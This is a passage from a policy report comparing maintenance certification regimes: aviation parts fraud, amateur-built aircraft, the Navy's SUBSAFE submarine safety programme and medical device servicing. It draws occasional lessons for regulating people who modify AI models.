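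The board recommended that the FAA forbid inspectors to approve work for which they had trained the mechanic, require a full functional test after work on critical flight systems, and make airlines keep their own staff on site during much of the contracted work on required inspection items. The aircraft's manufacturer, Raytheon Aircraft, added a test to its procedure five weeks after the crash. But requiring a test does not ensure that mechanics perform it. In October 2003, a mechanic at another airline, CommutAir, left out a functional test that an FAA airworthiness directive had made compulsory, and so missed an incorrectly installed trim wheel.

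### AOG Technics and its forged certificates

The mechanics in Tulsa and Huntington made honest mistakes, but Jose Zamora was trying to deceive the regulator. He ran AOG Technics, a British company that bought and sold aircraft parts, and he forged the parts' certificates from January 2019 to July 2023.

Authorised release certificates allow a mechanic to fit a part made by strangers on another continent. An approved inspector at the factory or repair company checks the part and signs the certificate, which identifies the part and the company releasing it. Nobody may put a part into service without suitable papers, even if it appears perfect.

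In *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*, the judge, Picken (2026), said that an employee of the Portuguese airline TAP sent Zamora about 140 apparently genuine certificates, and he altered the details. Later a graphic designer made him editable versions. He also seems to have invented staff, including a quality director called David Stevens. AOG sold 60,234 parts with false certificates to 50 customers for about £6.9 million, roughly 90% of its revenue. Many were bolts, seals and washers for the CFM56, an engine used on Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. According to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* (2026), Zamora ran the scheme from his home in Surrey.

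It came to light almost by chance. In 2023, TAP was discussing the correct configuration of a damper with CFM International, the engine's manufacturer, and mentioned that it had bought some of the same parts from AOG. TAP sent over the details of a certificate supposedly from Safran, one of CFM's two parent companies, but the person who had signed it did not work there.

Any of AOG's customers could have discovered the fraud earlier by asking Safran. Each genuine certificate has a tracking number, and its issuer must keep a copy so that others can verify it. But buyers generally trusted the paper certificates without checking them. A central register that they had to consult before fitting a part, or a digital signature that their software could check, would have made the fraud much harder.

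After TAP raised the question, the same records helped the industry find the parts. British and European regulators published warnings on 4 August 2023, about six weeks after TAP's message. They asked airlines and repair companies to search their records for anything from AOG and check each certificate with its supposed issuer. TAP traced parts to 52 engines. American Airlines, which had never dealt with AOG directly, found them in 28. Airlines grounded aircraft while mechanics replaced the parts.

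Picken did not attribute any accident to the parts, and Zamora maintained that he had believed they were airworthy. The judge replied that nobody could know whether they were, because no approved inspector had verified them. In February 2026, he sentenced Zamora to four years and eight months in prison and banned him from running a company for eight years. The Serious Fraud Office's *AOG Technics Ltd* lists the proceeds-of-crime case as still open.

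For four and a half years, the forged papers passed through a system that regulators in many countries had spent decades building. Forging a certificate for an AI model would be no harder than editing a PDF, unless whoever relied on the certificate checked it with the issuer.

### Amateur-built aircraft

Americans who build their own aircraft are largely free to maintain and alter them. The builder must do most of the construction for education or recreation. After that, an owner who is not a certified mechanic may replace the engine or change the wing without approved data or a supplemental type certificate. The main check is a yearly inspection by a certified mechanic or by the original builder, who can obtain a repairman certificate for that one aircraft. The builder's certificate does not pass to later owners.

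In return, the FAA bars these aircraft from carrying passengers or freight for hire. A new one must also complete test flying in an assigned area, typically 25 or 40 hours, before the pilot can take ordinary passengers. A major change requires more test flying. The FAA lets people take risks with their own lives that it would not let an airline take with its customers' lives.

The NTSB's 2012 study, *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft*, found that amateur-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the American general aviation fleet, which excludes airlines and the military. In 2011, they had about 15% of the fleet's accidents and 21% of its fatal ones. An amateur-built aircraft was therefore about 1.6 times as likely as another general aviation aircraft to have an accident that year, and 2.4 times as likely to have a fatal one. Amateur-built aircraft tend to fly fewer hours, so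 the difference per hour of flying was probably larger.

Uncertified maintenance does not explain the whole difference. Most of these aircraft also have uncertified designs, some have engines that were not made for aviation, and pilots have to learn how an unfamiliar aircraft handles. The study found that loss of control and engine failure were the most common types of accident, while structural failure was uncommon. A large share of the accidents happened early in an aircraft's life or soon after someone bought it used. In 2011, more accidents happened on a new owner's first flight in a used aircraft than on the first flight of a newly built one.

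A used aircraft has already flown safely under a previous owner, so accidents on a new owner's first flight suggest that the pilot's inexperience with the aircraft is often to blame. Better training for buyers might prevent more of these accidents than requiring certified mechanics to do the maintenance. Engine failures are a stronger argument for controlling the maintenance itself, but the figures do not separate failures caused by bad repairs from those caused by badly designed fuel systems.

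Restricting use works for amateur-built aircraft because most of the danger falls on people who have accepted it. The same approach could suit a hobbyist who fine-tunes a weak language model to write stories. It would be much less suitable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the people at risk would not have accepted the danger.

### What the accident record can show

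Maintenance causes a minority of airline accidents. Richard Sears of Boeing analysed 93 major accidents from 1959 to 1983 and found deficiencies in maintenance or inspection in about 12% of them. This figure is old, and such estimates depend heavily on how the analyst classifies accidents. Flight 5481, for example, could count as a maintenance accident, a loading accident or both.

A low share of accidents caused by maintenance does not prove that certification works. Certified mechanics might be doing the work well, or modern aircraft might have enough backup systems to survive a good deal of bad work. Airline flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but in that time manufacturers also built more reliable engines, airlines improved pilot training, and new instruments began to warn crews about mountains and other aircraft. Certified maintenance was in place throughout, and there is no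 comparable group of airlines that operated without it, so nobody can say how much of the improvement it produced.

Some narrower benefits are easier to establish. The DC-10 figures support the manufacturer's procedure, but not the certification of people or companies, because certified airlines both followed the procedure and departed from it. In the AOG case, traceable records let airlines locate suspect parts in engines around the world. The FAA also used its power to ground a type of aircraft, keeping the American DC-10 fleet out of the air until inspectors had checked the pylons. The value of mechanics' mandatory examinations is much harder to measure.

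Independent inspection catches some mistakes and misses others. It failed at Huntington, but nobody counts the mistakes that inspectors catch every night in other hangars, so a list of crashes makes inspection look less effective than it is.

The regulator's supervision may be the weakest part of the system. In January 2000, an Alaska Airlines jet crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board, after a poorly lubricated part of its tail controls failed. The Transportation Department's inspector general then asked why routine FAA surveillance had not found the problems in the airline's system for monitoring its own maintenance. In a 2001 report, which the NTSB quotes, the inspector general concluded that the FAA had "placed limited emphasis" on such systems. At the time of the Charlotte crash, the FAA's main guidance on them was less than a page long.

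Government auditors have found similar weaknesses in the supervision of repair stations. The Government Accountability Office reported in *FAA Oversight of Repair Stations Needs Improvement* (1997) that teams of inspectors uncovered more serious and long-standing problems than the single inspectors the FAA usually relied on. In 2003, the inspector general's *Review of Air Carriers' Use of Aircraft Repair Stations* found that airlines were sending more work to outside companies while the FAA still concentrated on the airlines' own facilities. An authority that certified AI modifiers would need enough staff to visit them and any outside companies that took over their work.

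### Costs

Airlines worldwide spend more than $100 billion a year on maintenance, repair and overhaul. They would spend most of this under any set of rules, because engines wear out. The cost of certification is the extra spending on approved training, inspection, records and slower procedures.

American's use of a forklift shows roughly how large that extra cost can be for one job. At $100 an hour, the 200 hours of labour it saved would cost $20,000 per aircraft, before counting the revenue an airline loses while the aircraft is in the hangar. According to the FAA, changing an engine took about 24 hours on a DC-10, compared with four on the smaller DC-9, so American had good reason to look for a faster method. If a safe procedure is expensive, competent people will probably look for ways around it.

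Mechanics bear part of the cost because those who qualify through work rather than school earn less than certified mechanics while they gain the required experience. The long preparation also makes it hard to expand the workforce quickly. Boeing forecast in 2025 that the world would need about 710,000 new maintenance technicians over the next 20 years, though this is a manufacturer's forecast of demand rather than a measured shortage.

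Regulators can also be short of staff. FAA and McDonnell Douglas witnesses told the NTSB that certifying the DC-10 took far more work than the FAA's staff could do, so the agency delegated some of it to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA kept the most critical tests for itself, and its pilots flew 90% of the 500 hours of flight testing that the programme required.

Strict paperwork rules can be expensive even when the hardware is sound. Picken put the known losses from AOG's fraud at £39.3 million, about nine times what AOG had charged for the parts, but noted the defence's point that some items might overlap. American lost $29.2 million, or roughly $1 million for each affected engine, and more than half of its losses came from leasing replacement engines. Some of the parts may have been good, but the airline could not show it without genuine certificates.

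Staff shortages can also undermine rules that require qualified people. At Huntington, the only inspector had four nights off each week. On those nights the foreman did the inspections, and the contractor gave the foreman's job to a mechanic who had not finished his own training on the Beech 1900D.

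## The US Navy's submarine safety programme

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 220 miles off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people on board. It had just spent nine months at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard for work after its first period of service. Less than two months later, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it recover from flooding, and controls all later work that disturbs those parts. Like the civil aviation rules, SUBSAFE requires qualified organisations and approved instructions, but it also requires much more evidence about each part.

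### What sank Thresher

The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* gives only a probable cause. Water probably entered the engine room through an opening two to five inches across. An electrical fault then shut down the reactor, so the crew could not drive the submarine upwards. Their last resort was to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but that system was too weak and prone to freezing. The court said that nobody could work out exactly what had happened from the available information, and warned that people might come to accept its conjectures as fact.

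One of the main causes the court suspected was the failure of a silver-brazed joint, in which a melted silver alloy bonds a pipe to its fitting. Thresher had about 3,000 of these joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of the older ones with ultrasound, then a new technique, and about 14% failed. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, the officer responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, extrapolated from this rate to more than 400 substandard joints in testimony to Congress (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). His estimate assumes the 145 were typical of the rest.

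The shipyard had reason to worry about the joints before Thresher's dive. A five-inch joint on another submarine, USS Barbel, had failed at about 650 feet in 1960. More than a fifth of the joints that the yard tested on USS Skipjack had also failed ultrasonic tests, but the yard did not report this to the Navy's Bureau of Ships. Captain John Guerry, a shipyard officer, told the court that his people had tested 284 joints on Skipjack, about twice as many as on Thresher. They had to identify each joint they tested on Thresher, which they had not done on Skipjack. Guerry said that they "let paperwork bog them down", though the safety programme set up after the disaster would require far more of it.

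In an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute, volunteer researchers attribute the loss of Thresher mainly to how deep it could dive. It could reach 1,300 feet, compared with 700 for earlier designs, but the Navy had not improved its specifications, repairs and procedures to match. In a drill at the pier before the last voyage, the crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak. After the loss, the Navy ran a long test of the ballast system on a sister submarine and found ice blocking the strainers in the air pipes.

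Bruce Rule, who analysed the underwater recordings of the sinking for the Navy, rejected the flooding theory. In *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, he pointed out that the crew reported only "minor difficulties" about five minutes before the hull collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with a jet of water at that depth. He thought an electrical failure had stopped the reactor's coolant pumps first. *55 Years After Thresher Disaster, Navy Still Keeps Secrets on Sub Loss* (2018) quotes James Bryant, a retired submarine officer, as saying that the court did not trust the acoustic evidence. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because, according to a later U.S. Naval Institute article, Rule said the acoustic chart the Navy eventually released was not the one he had used.

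If Rule was right, SUBSAFE's requirements for pipes and valves address a danger that did not sink Thresher. The requirements for recovery would still have mattered, because a working ballast system might have saved the submarine whatever first went wrong. The bad joints were also dangerous, and the court noted that several other submarines had nearly sunk after similar failures.

### The boundary and the evidence

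SUBSAFE applies only inside the certification boundary, which includes the pressure hull, the systems that contain or touch seawater, and the systems the crew needs to recover from a flood. Diagrams in the Boundary Books show which parts of each class of submarine are inside. NASA (2002), which studied SUBSAFE for ideas it could use in human spaceflight, found that the Navy managed reactors, weapons and fire under separate arrangements. Sullivan, a former commander of Naval Sea Systems Command, later said in a lecture that SUBSAFE covers "flooding and flooding recovery; that's it" (McKnight, 2019).

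The narrow scope lets the Navy be very strict without applying the same rules to areas such as the galley. Workers can also tell fairly clearly whether a job needs special control. Work on the boundary between certified and uncertified parts counts as SUBSAFE work, according to *Change Synopsis D4* from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships.

The Navy certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing of what is inside the boundary. For a seawater valve, the design must withstand the pressure at the submarine's greatest permitted depth. The metal must be the alloy on the drawing, the people who made and fitted the valve must have followed the required process, and the installed valve must pass its tests. A valve made from the wrong alloy fails certification even if its welds are perfect.

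Control of the material starts with the purchase contract, which must state the Navy's requirements, and continues through delivery, marking, storage and installation. Shipyards inspect critical material when it arrives. Before fitting a part, workers can check its markings against a Navy database.

All of this has to produce objective quality evidence, which NASA defines as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service that rests on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. Weld records, pressure-test results and signed assembly forms qualify, but an experienced welder's assurance that a joint is sound does not. Sullivan told Congress that without such evidence the Navy cannot certify a part, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The Navy may therefore have to repeat good work because somebody lost the record of it. It keeps the evidence for the life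 of the submarine, so an engineer can look up what happened to a valve decades earlier.

### One valve through re-entry control

Once the Navy has certified a part, anyone doing work that might change its approved configuration must use re-entry control, a procedure for authorising the work, recording it and restoring the certification afterwards. For example, if a certified valve on a seawater cooling pipe starts to leak while the submarine is in a shipyard, workers must use re-entry control for any repair that might change the valve's approved configuration.

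A planner looks up the valve, finds it inside the boundary and prepares a package of instructions, with the materials and tests the job requires. An authorised person must approve the re-entry before a mechanic touches the valve. *UFC 4-390-01* (2003), a Defense Department manual for facilities on land, describes a similar form. Each form covers only one system and gives the reason for the work and a serial number from a log. If the job spreads to a second system, the technician needs a second form. Any revision gets a new letter and stays attached to the original. A supervisor can see from the log which systems people have opened.

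The mechanic isolates the valve, opens it and finds a damaged seat, the surface that the valve closes against. The mechanic checks that the markings on a new seat match the records, fits it, and writes down the required measurements during the work. Workers then put the valve under pressure and record whether it leaks. Even if the mechanic had found no damage, the Navy would need evidence that the valve was sound after it was closed again.

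Everyone who authorised the job, did it, or certified the work and testing must sign. Someone independent of the work checks that the documents are complete. Reviewers also check that the test records are accurate and every certification is correct before they close the re-entry. At Portsmouth, the valve counts as certified again only after the shipyard's quality assurance office gives the final signature.

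The valve might not meet a requirement, for example because the new seat is slightly the wrong size and no replacement will be available for months. Neither the mechanic nor the manager may decide that it is close enough, even if the submarine is running late. They can wait for another part or ask for a formal departure from the specification. If they ask, an engineer whom NAVSEA has authorised to make decisions in that technical field must identify the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. NAVSEA also lets some shipyards decide on small deviations themselves, within written limits.

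An approved departure from the drawing becomes part of the valve's record, so the next mechanic will know about it. If the engineer rejects the departure, the yard has to fix the problem before the Navy will certify the work.

Parts also deteriorate when nobody works on them. The Navy therefore sets intervals for inspecting and testing critical equipment, and it can forbid a submarine to dive if an inspection is overdue. Only NAVSEA can grant a waiver.

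### Who can stop a submarine

NAVSEA divides power over SUBSAFE among three offices. A programme manager runs the construction or overhaul and answers for its cost and schedule. The technical authority writes the requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. The safety office audits the work for compliance. At the end of a major overhaul, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present. Any of the three can halt the certification over an unresolved problem.

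In the Navy's programme, managers under pressure to finish a job cannot relax the standard for it. By contrast, when NASA compared itself with the Navy in December 2002, managers of individual NASA programmes had full authority over their own technical requirements. Six weeks later, NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven. The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle.

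Contractors have little freedom inside the boundary either. The Navy generally specifies the method as well as the result, and contractors need formal approval to change the method. A shipyard could not have done what American Airlines did when it replaced an approved procedure on its own authority and began removing DC-10 engines with a forklift.

Safety can also be managed without a separate office. NASA (2003) found in a second study that Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, has no such office. Its ordinary managers are responsible for safety, and important decisions need the agreement of all the relevant technical managers. By 2003 its plants had run for more than 5,400 reactor-years. However, it could rely on exceptionally well-trained staff and long relationships with three main contractors, which a regulator of thousands of unrelated companies would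 not have.

### Audits and a recording of a collapsing hull

The safety office carries out two main kinds of audit. A functional audit examines an organisation, such as a shipyard, an engineering office or NAVSEA's own headquarters, to check whether its methods can produce certifiable work. A certification audit examines one submarine after construction or a major overhaul. In 2002, a shipyard had to finish 95% of its re-entry packages before it could request a certification audit.

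Auditors check a broad sample of the work and then examine at least three critical components in depth. For a ballast valve, they might trace the evidence from the material to the final test. Overhauls of less than six months do not require a headquarters audit of the submarine. The shipyard's quality staff and the submarine force audit these overhauls, and headquarters later checks the shipyard's system.

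Portsmouth also investigated about 140 problems a year in meetings that began with statements from the people involved. The yard could not use the results to discipline a worker, although workers could get into trouble for failing to report a mistake. If a problem might affect another yard, Portsmouth had to send a preliminary warning within 24 hours and a full report within ten days. The Charlotte crash might not have happened if the mechanics at Huntington had admitted doubt early.

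NAVSEA's submarine staff must attend SUBSAFE training every year. Most of them are too young to remember the loss of the submarine Thresher in 1963. They watch a video about it and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the instructor reminds them that people were dying as it happened. The training also covers failures elsewhere, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

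### What the safety record proves

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Sullivan testified in 2003 that it had lost only one since then, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and the Navy has never lost a certified submarine at sea.

At the old loss rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines in the 63 years since Thresher. It has lost one, and the difference is far too large to be luck. But the old rate includes the small, primitive boats of the First World War and the 1920s, so it is weak evidence of how many modern submarines the Navy would have lost without SUBSAFE.

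A fairer comparison starts in 1945. Between then and Thresher, the Navy lost two other submarines at sea: USS Cochino in 1949, after battery explosions and a fire, and USS Stickleback in 1958, after a collision. SUBSAFE is not designed to prevent battery fires or collisions, so Thresher is the only loss in those 18 years of the kind it is meant to prevent, and even Thresher counts only if the court was broadly right about why it sank.

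If such losses happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of having none is e^−λ, where λ is the expected number of losses. At one loss every 18 years, λ is 3.5 over 63 years, and the probability of having none by chance is about 3%. But nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a single event. If the true rate was one every 40 years, λ is about 1.6 and the probability is about 21%. The fleet has also shrunk since the Cold War, which makes a run without losses more likely still.

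The near misses are better evidence that the danger was real and that somebody removed it. However, the Navy changed much besides certification after the loss of Thresher. The court recommended welded joints for larger pipes, valves that crews could close remotely, stronger ballast systems, better simulators and new procedures for deep dives. The Navy also approved a way to use the reactor's remaining heat for propulsion after a shutdown. Some of these changes became SUBSAFE requirements, so there is no clean way to separate the effect of certification from that of better design and training.

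The claim also depends on what counts as a loss. In 2012, a shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami in dry dock at Portsmouth, and the Navy scrapped the submarine because repairs would have cost too much. Miami was not lost at sea, and fire is outside SUBSAFE's scope. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the sinking of Scorpion, but this is the Navy's own judgment, and the cause of the sinking is still disputed.

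SUBSAFE addresses known causes of flooding and requires someone to check the repairs, so it has probably prevented some losses, though how many is unknown.

### Complacency in the 1980s

By the mid-1980s, SUBSAFE had gone more than 20 years without losing a certified submarine, and people were becoming careless. NAVSEA ordered a review of the whole programme in 1984 and set up an independent safety office the next year. Its auditors found discrepancies inside the certification boundary. Several certified components had also failed or been involved in incidents, which raised doubts about the quality of the work.

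The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior experts, and the Challenger disaster in January 1986 made their work more urgent. The reviews found that past success had encouraged complacency. People had started to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements, and were lax about keeping submarines in their approved configuration.

The Navy discovered the decline by inspecting parts and records and by taking small incidents seriously. Nobody could have detected it from the number of sinkings, which was still zero, because a submarine can survive a good deal of bad work before several faults combine to sink it.

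### Bradken's false test results

Bradken, which had a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarines. Shipbuilders used the castings in hulls, and the Navy required tests of their strength and toughness. Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified results for more than 240 batches of steel, according to the Justice Department. The foundry supplied substandard castings over about 30 years, beginning long before Bradken bought it in 2008.

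Thomas changed failing results to passing ones. One test measured the steel's toughness at −100°F, and she told investigators she had thought this requirement was stupid. In 2017 a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered test cards. Bradken told the Navy about discrepancies but at first suggested that fraud had not caused them. The company paid $10.9 million in a 2020 settlement, and in 2022 a judge sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison.

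SUBSAFE's rules require recorded facts, but Bradken's records contained invented results. Everyone who handled the records later could check that the paperwork was complete, compare the numbers with the specification and sign in good faith. Someone needed to check the results at the source, as with the forged certificates for aircraft parts from AOG Technics. An independent laboratory that retested a few castings each year would have had many chances to discover the fraud.

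No submarine is known to have sunk or suffered a hull failure because of the castings. The designs may have had enough spare strength, or the hulls may never have been exposed to the conditions in which brittle steel breaks. The Navy took steps to keep the affected submarines safe, but it must pay for extra monitoring and maintenance.

### The 2026 inspection

The most recent outside review is the *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026), by the inspector general of the Department of War, a secondary name for the Defense Department. It examined the oversight of three Virginia-class attack submarines, USS New Hampshire, USS John Warner and USS Oregon. It found in April that the oversight was effective and made no recommendations.

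The review found that the Navy's own inspectors had discovered problems. In June 2023, New Hampshire's squadron judged the submarine's SUBSAFE programme below standard and reported six deficiencies, two of which required immediate correction. The crew investigated the causes and reported its corrections within the deadlines of 15 days for urgent problems and 60 days for the rest. A checklist completed before the submarine went to sea showed that no urgent correction was outstanding.

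NAVSEA made five recommendations in 2024 and ten in 2025 in its audits of the office that manages attack submarines. By April 2026, the office had dealt with 14 of the 15. The remaining one concerned its failure to keep certain serialised records properly, and NAVSEA had given the office until the end of May to resolve it. The submarine force gave satisfactory ratings in every category in its six audits of the two squadrons.

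The inspector general's sample was small. The team chose three submarines that were in port and examined four packages of completed maintenance work from two of them. The third, Oregon, left before the team could collect its records. The review mostly tested whether the Navy had carried out the required inspections and followed up on the findings. It is good evidence that the oversight was operating on these three submarines. But such a review would probably not have caught Bradken's false results, because they came with all the expected signatures.

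### Money, paperwork and delay

The Navy does not appear to publish a separate cost for SUBSAFE. Much of the expense comes from certified materials and the labour for planning, testing, inspection and records. The Navy would do some of this work even without SUBSAFE, such as testing valves before a submarine goes to sea.

According to NASA's account, before a submarine arrived for a major overhaul, planners had to write and approve all the instructions for the first 60 days and plan 60% of the whole job. The programme also needs experienced engineers. NAVSEA was losing about 750 a year by 1998, and it hired more graduates than it had posts for so that older staff could train them. In 2003, Sullivan was still worried about having enough people to oversee construction and maintenance.

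The Navy has cut some costs without abandoning the requirements. Planners reuse instructions for submarines of the same class, and they have used data on how parts wear to replace some of the very cautious maintenance schedules of the late 1960s. Someone with technical authority must still approve a change in schedule.

Delays in submarine maintenance are much easier to measure. The Government Accountability Office calculated in 2018 that attack submarines had lost 10,363 days since 2008 waiting for shipyards or staying in them too long. The Navy spent more than $1.5 billion supporting these submarines while they could not operate. In 2020 the office reported that the four naval shipyards had finished 38 of 51 overhauls late over five years. The late submarine overhauls overran by an average of 225 days.

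SUBSAFE does not explain all of these delays. The auditors mainly blamed unplanned repairs and a shortage of workers, especially experienced ones. The Congressional Budget Office also concluded in 2021 that the shipyards had too few workers for upcoming submarine maintenance. Aircraft carriers do not need SUBSAFE certification, yet their late overhauls still ran over by an average of 113 days. Submarine delays were longer, but the difference does not measure SUBSAFE's effect, because the shipyards gave attack submarines lower priority than carriers and ballistic-missile submarines.

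SUBSAFE can make a shortage of shipyard space more damaging, because a submarine with overdue maintenance may not dive. USS Boise lost its permission to dive in 2017 while it waited for an overhaul. The rule worked as intended, but the Navy had to pay for a crew and a submarine it could not use.

### Software that steers a submarine

The Navy's closest experience with certifying software comes from submarine controls. On the Seawolf class, computers help operate the rudder and diving planes, but the crew can disconnect the computers and return to purely hydraulic control. USS Virginia, the first of the next class, was the first American submarine to rely mainly on computers for steering and diving.

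SUBSAFE's existing methods did not cover how to certify such a system. NAVSEA formed a team from the technical authority, the safety office and Virginia's programme office to examine how software could affect steering, diving and recovery from flooding. The team wrote ten rules for critical functions, the most important of which was that software must never be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew.

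This rule limits the damage from faults that testing misses. Engineers do not have to prove the software is perfect if the crew can notice a problem and override the software in time. Adapting the rule to a language model would require an equivalent of the crew, which is hard to provide once strangers are running the model on their own computers.

Electric Boat, which designed the Virginia class, also required its software suppliers to submit plans for development, testing and version control. Its engineers worked at the suppliers' sites and analysed the original version of the software as well as changes to its requirements and design. Navy laboratories separately checked the critical software. However, the people responsible for this check worked within the ship-control team and did not report separately to more senior managers, so they were less independent than SUBSAFE's auditors. In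 2002, almost 40 years after the Navy wrote its first SUBSAFE rules for pipes and valves, NASA described the Navy's approach as conservative but still evolving.

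## Medical devices: uncertified repairers and AI changes approved in advance

In the United States, a company can repair a hospital's ventilator without a certificate from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. This is far looser than the rules for aircraft or submarines, although a bad ventilator repair can also kill someone. The FDA is much stricter about work that changes what a device does, but since December 2022 it has had explicit power to approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. This power matters most for devices that contain AI.

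### Who repairs medical devices

Manufacturers repair many of their own medical devices, but hospital engineers and independent companies also do repairs. The FDA has no register of the independent companies. When it tried to count all firms that service devices, it found 4,791 in a commercial database. Only 34 of 130 known servicers appeared in that database, so the FDA estimated the true total at between 16,520 and 20,830.

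The FDA believes it has legal authority to regulate repair but has generally chosen not to use it. In 1996 it left independent servicers out of its quality rules, citing competition among other issues, and said it would cover them in a separate rule, which it had not started by 2018. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024), the FDA was still refraining from enforcement against independent companies that only service devices.

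Other authorities supervise some of this work. A hospital that wants federal payments must maintain its equipment as the manufacturer recommends, or follow a documented alternative that qualified staff have judged safe. Nearly all states regulate people who service equipment that emits radiation, for example by requiring registration or a licence. Manufacturers of diagnostic X-ray systems must also supply instructions for assembling, adjusting and testing them, at no more than the cost of publication and distribution.

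### The 2018 study for Congress

In 2017 Congress told the FDA to report on the safety of device servicing. The FDA's *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* (2018) drew on 186 written comments, a two-day workshop, published research, complaints and accident reports. The literature search found 502 articles, but only one tried to assess the safety of servicing, and that study of powered wheelchairs did not record who had done the repairs.

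The agency also searched its database of device failures and injuries for reports from March 1992 to June 2017. It found 4,301 reports that mentioned a repair by a third party, including 40 deaths and 294 serious injuries. Only three of the deaths were reported in enough detail to conclude that servicing had caused or contributed to them. Two of the dead were engineers who were working on scanners. The third death occurred after a rail for lifting patients was reinstalled incorrectly.

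These figures do not measure how often repairs go wrong. Most reports do not record who serviced the device, when, or what they tested afterwards, so the database probably misses many bad repairs. On the other hand, manufacturers filed 4,240 of the 4,301 reports, and they compete with the independents.

ECRI Institute, an independent health research organisation, searched 2.1 million reports of the same kind from 2006 to 2015 and found only 86 in which servicing by a manufacturer or another company had caused the problem. It concluded that there was no safety problem, but the total appears to include reports about implants and disposable products, which nobody repairs, so the share would be higher among repairable devices alone. ECRI also reviewed 692 accidents it had investigated under contract and blamed servicing for six, which is under 1% but about 200 times the share in the reports.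 One reason for the difference may be that people were more likely to hire ECRI for serious or puzzling accidents, but an investigator is also more likely to find a bad repair than someone filling in a form.

The FDA found 40 complaints about inadequate servicing since 2009, 29 about manufacturers and 10 about independent companies. These counts don't show which group was more careful, because we don't know how many repairs each did.

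The FDA concluded that it had too little evidence to say whether there was a widespread problem that would justify new rules. It also found that many manufacturers and independent repairers did good work, and that the health system could not function without the independents. It declined to require the independents to register or report accidents, arguing that neither step would establish how safe their work was.

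That argument is only partly convincing. A list of companies would not reveal their error rates, but the FDA cannot calculate those rates without knowing who does repairs and how many they do. The FDA instead encouraged the industry to collect the data voluntarily. An authority that waited for proof of harm before regulating people who fine-tune AI models could wait indefinitely unless somebody was recording who had modified which model.

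### The right to repair

Manufacturers wanted the FDA to apply its existing quality rules to everyone who services devices. AdvaMed, one of their trade associations, told the workshop that untrained people were doing repairs with unsuitable equipment and parts of unknown origin. It added that harm from these repairs could stay hidden because independent repairers did not have to report it. Manufacturers also described cases that the FDA did not verify. In one, a third party servicing a ventilator assembled it incorrectly and left out a filter, and the ventilator then contributed to two deaths outside the United States.

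Device manufacturers' trade groups did not accept the FDA's decision. The Medical Imaging and Technology Alliance, which represents scanner makers, urged Congress to require registration and accident reports, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA passes on setting new regulations for medical device servicing*. AdvaMed's *Comments on FDA Report on the Quality, Safety and Effectiveness of Servicing* also disagreed with the agency "in key respects".

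The independents replied that manufacturers were causing some of the problems in the manufacturers' own complaints, by limiting places on training courses, charging high fees for them, and withholding manuals, parts and service software. Hospital engineers had similar complaints, and described urgent repairs during treatment that had averted a crisis for the patient. David Jamison of ECRI estimated that letting only manufacturers service equipment could more than double the cost (24x7, *ECRI Institute Research Underpins FDA Medical Device Servicing Report*). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, asked the FDA to avoid barriers to competition that brought no matching benefit.

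Supporters of a "right to repair" want the law to make manufacturers share what their own technicians use. By the end of 2017, legislators in several states had proposed such laws. The Illinois bill would have given owners and independent repairers the same diagnostic and repair documents as authorised repairers, and let them buy parts on fair terms. New York's bill excluded medical devices covered by federal law, and the Massachusetts bill excluded medical devices in the highest risk class.

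Manufacturers and independent repairers agreed that a good repair requires training, suitable parts and accurate technical information. The independents have the stronger argument about information, because a certified technician without the manual still has to guess. The manufacturers are right that someone should be able to trace a bad repair. A certification scheme for AI modifiers would need to address both points. If it required modifiers to have the original developer's safety information but did not require the developer to share it, the developer could decide who was allowed to compete with it.

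### When a repair becomes remanufacturing

The FDA found that most of the comments and reports blaming "servicing" for harm concerned remanufacturing. In one case, a camera killed a patient when it fell from a remanufactured imaging system that did not have FDA clearance.

Servicing returns a device to the manufacturer's original specifications and intended use, while remanufacturing significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use. The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) explains how to tell the two apart, much as aviation rules separate minor changes from major ones. The classification depends on the work done, whatever the company calls itself. A company should assess each change separately and then all of them together, because several small changes may add up to a significant one.

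For example, a hospital may need a new gradient coil, the part of an MRI scanner that varies the magnetic field across the body. Fitting a coil from another supplier with a slightly different shape but the same performance is a repair. Fitting one that produces a stronger peak gradient is remanufacturing, because it changes the images. Improvements also count as remanufacturing, such as putting a better lens from a newer endoscope into an older one, even though the FDA has already cleared the newer model.

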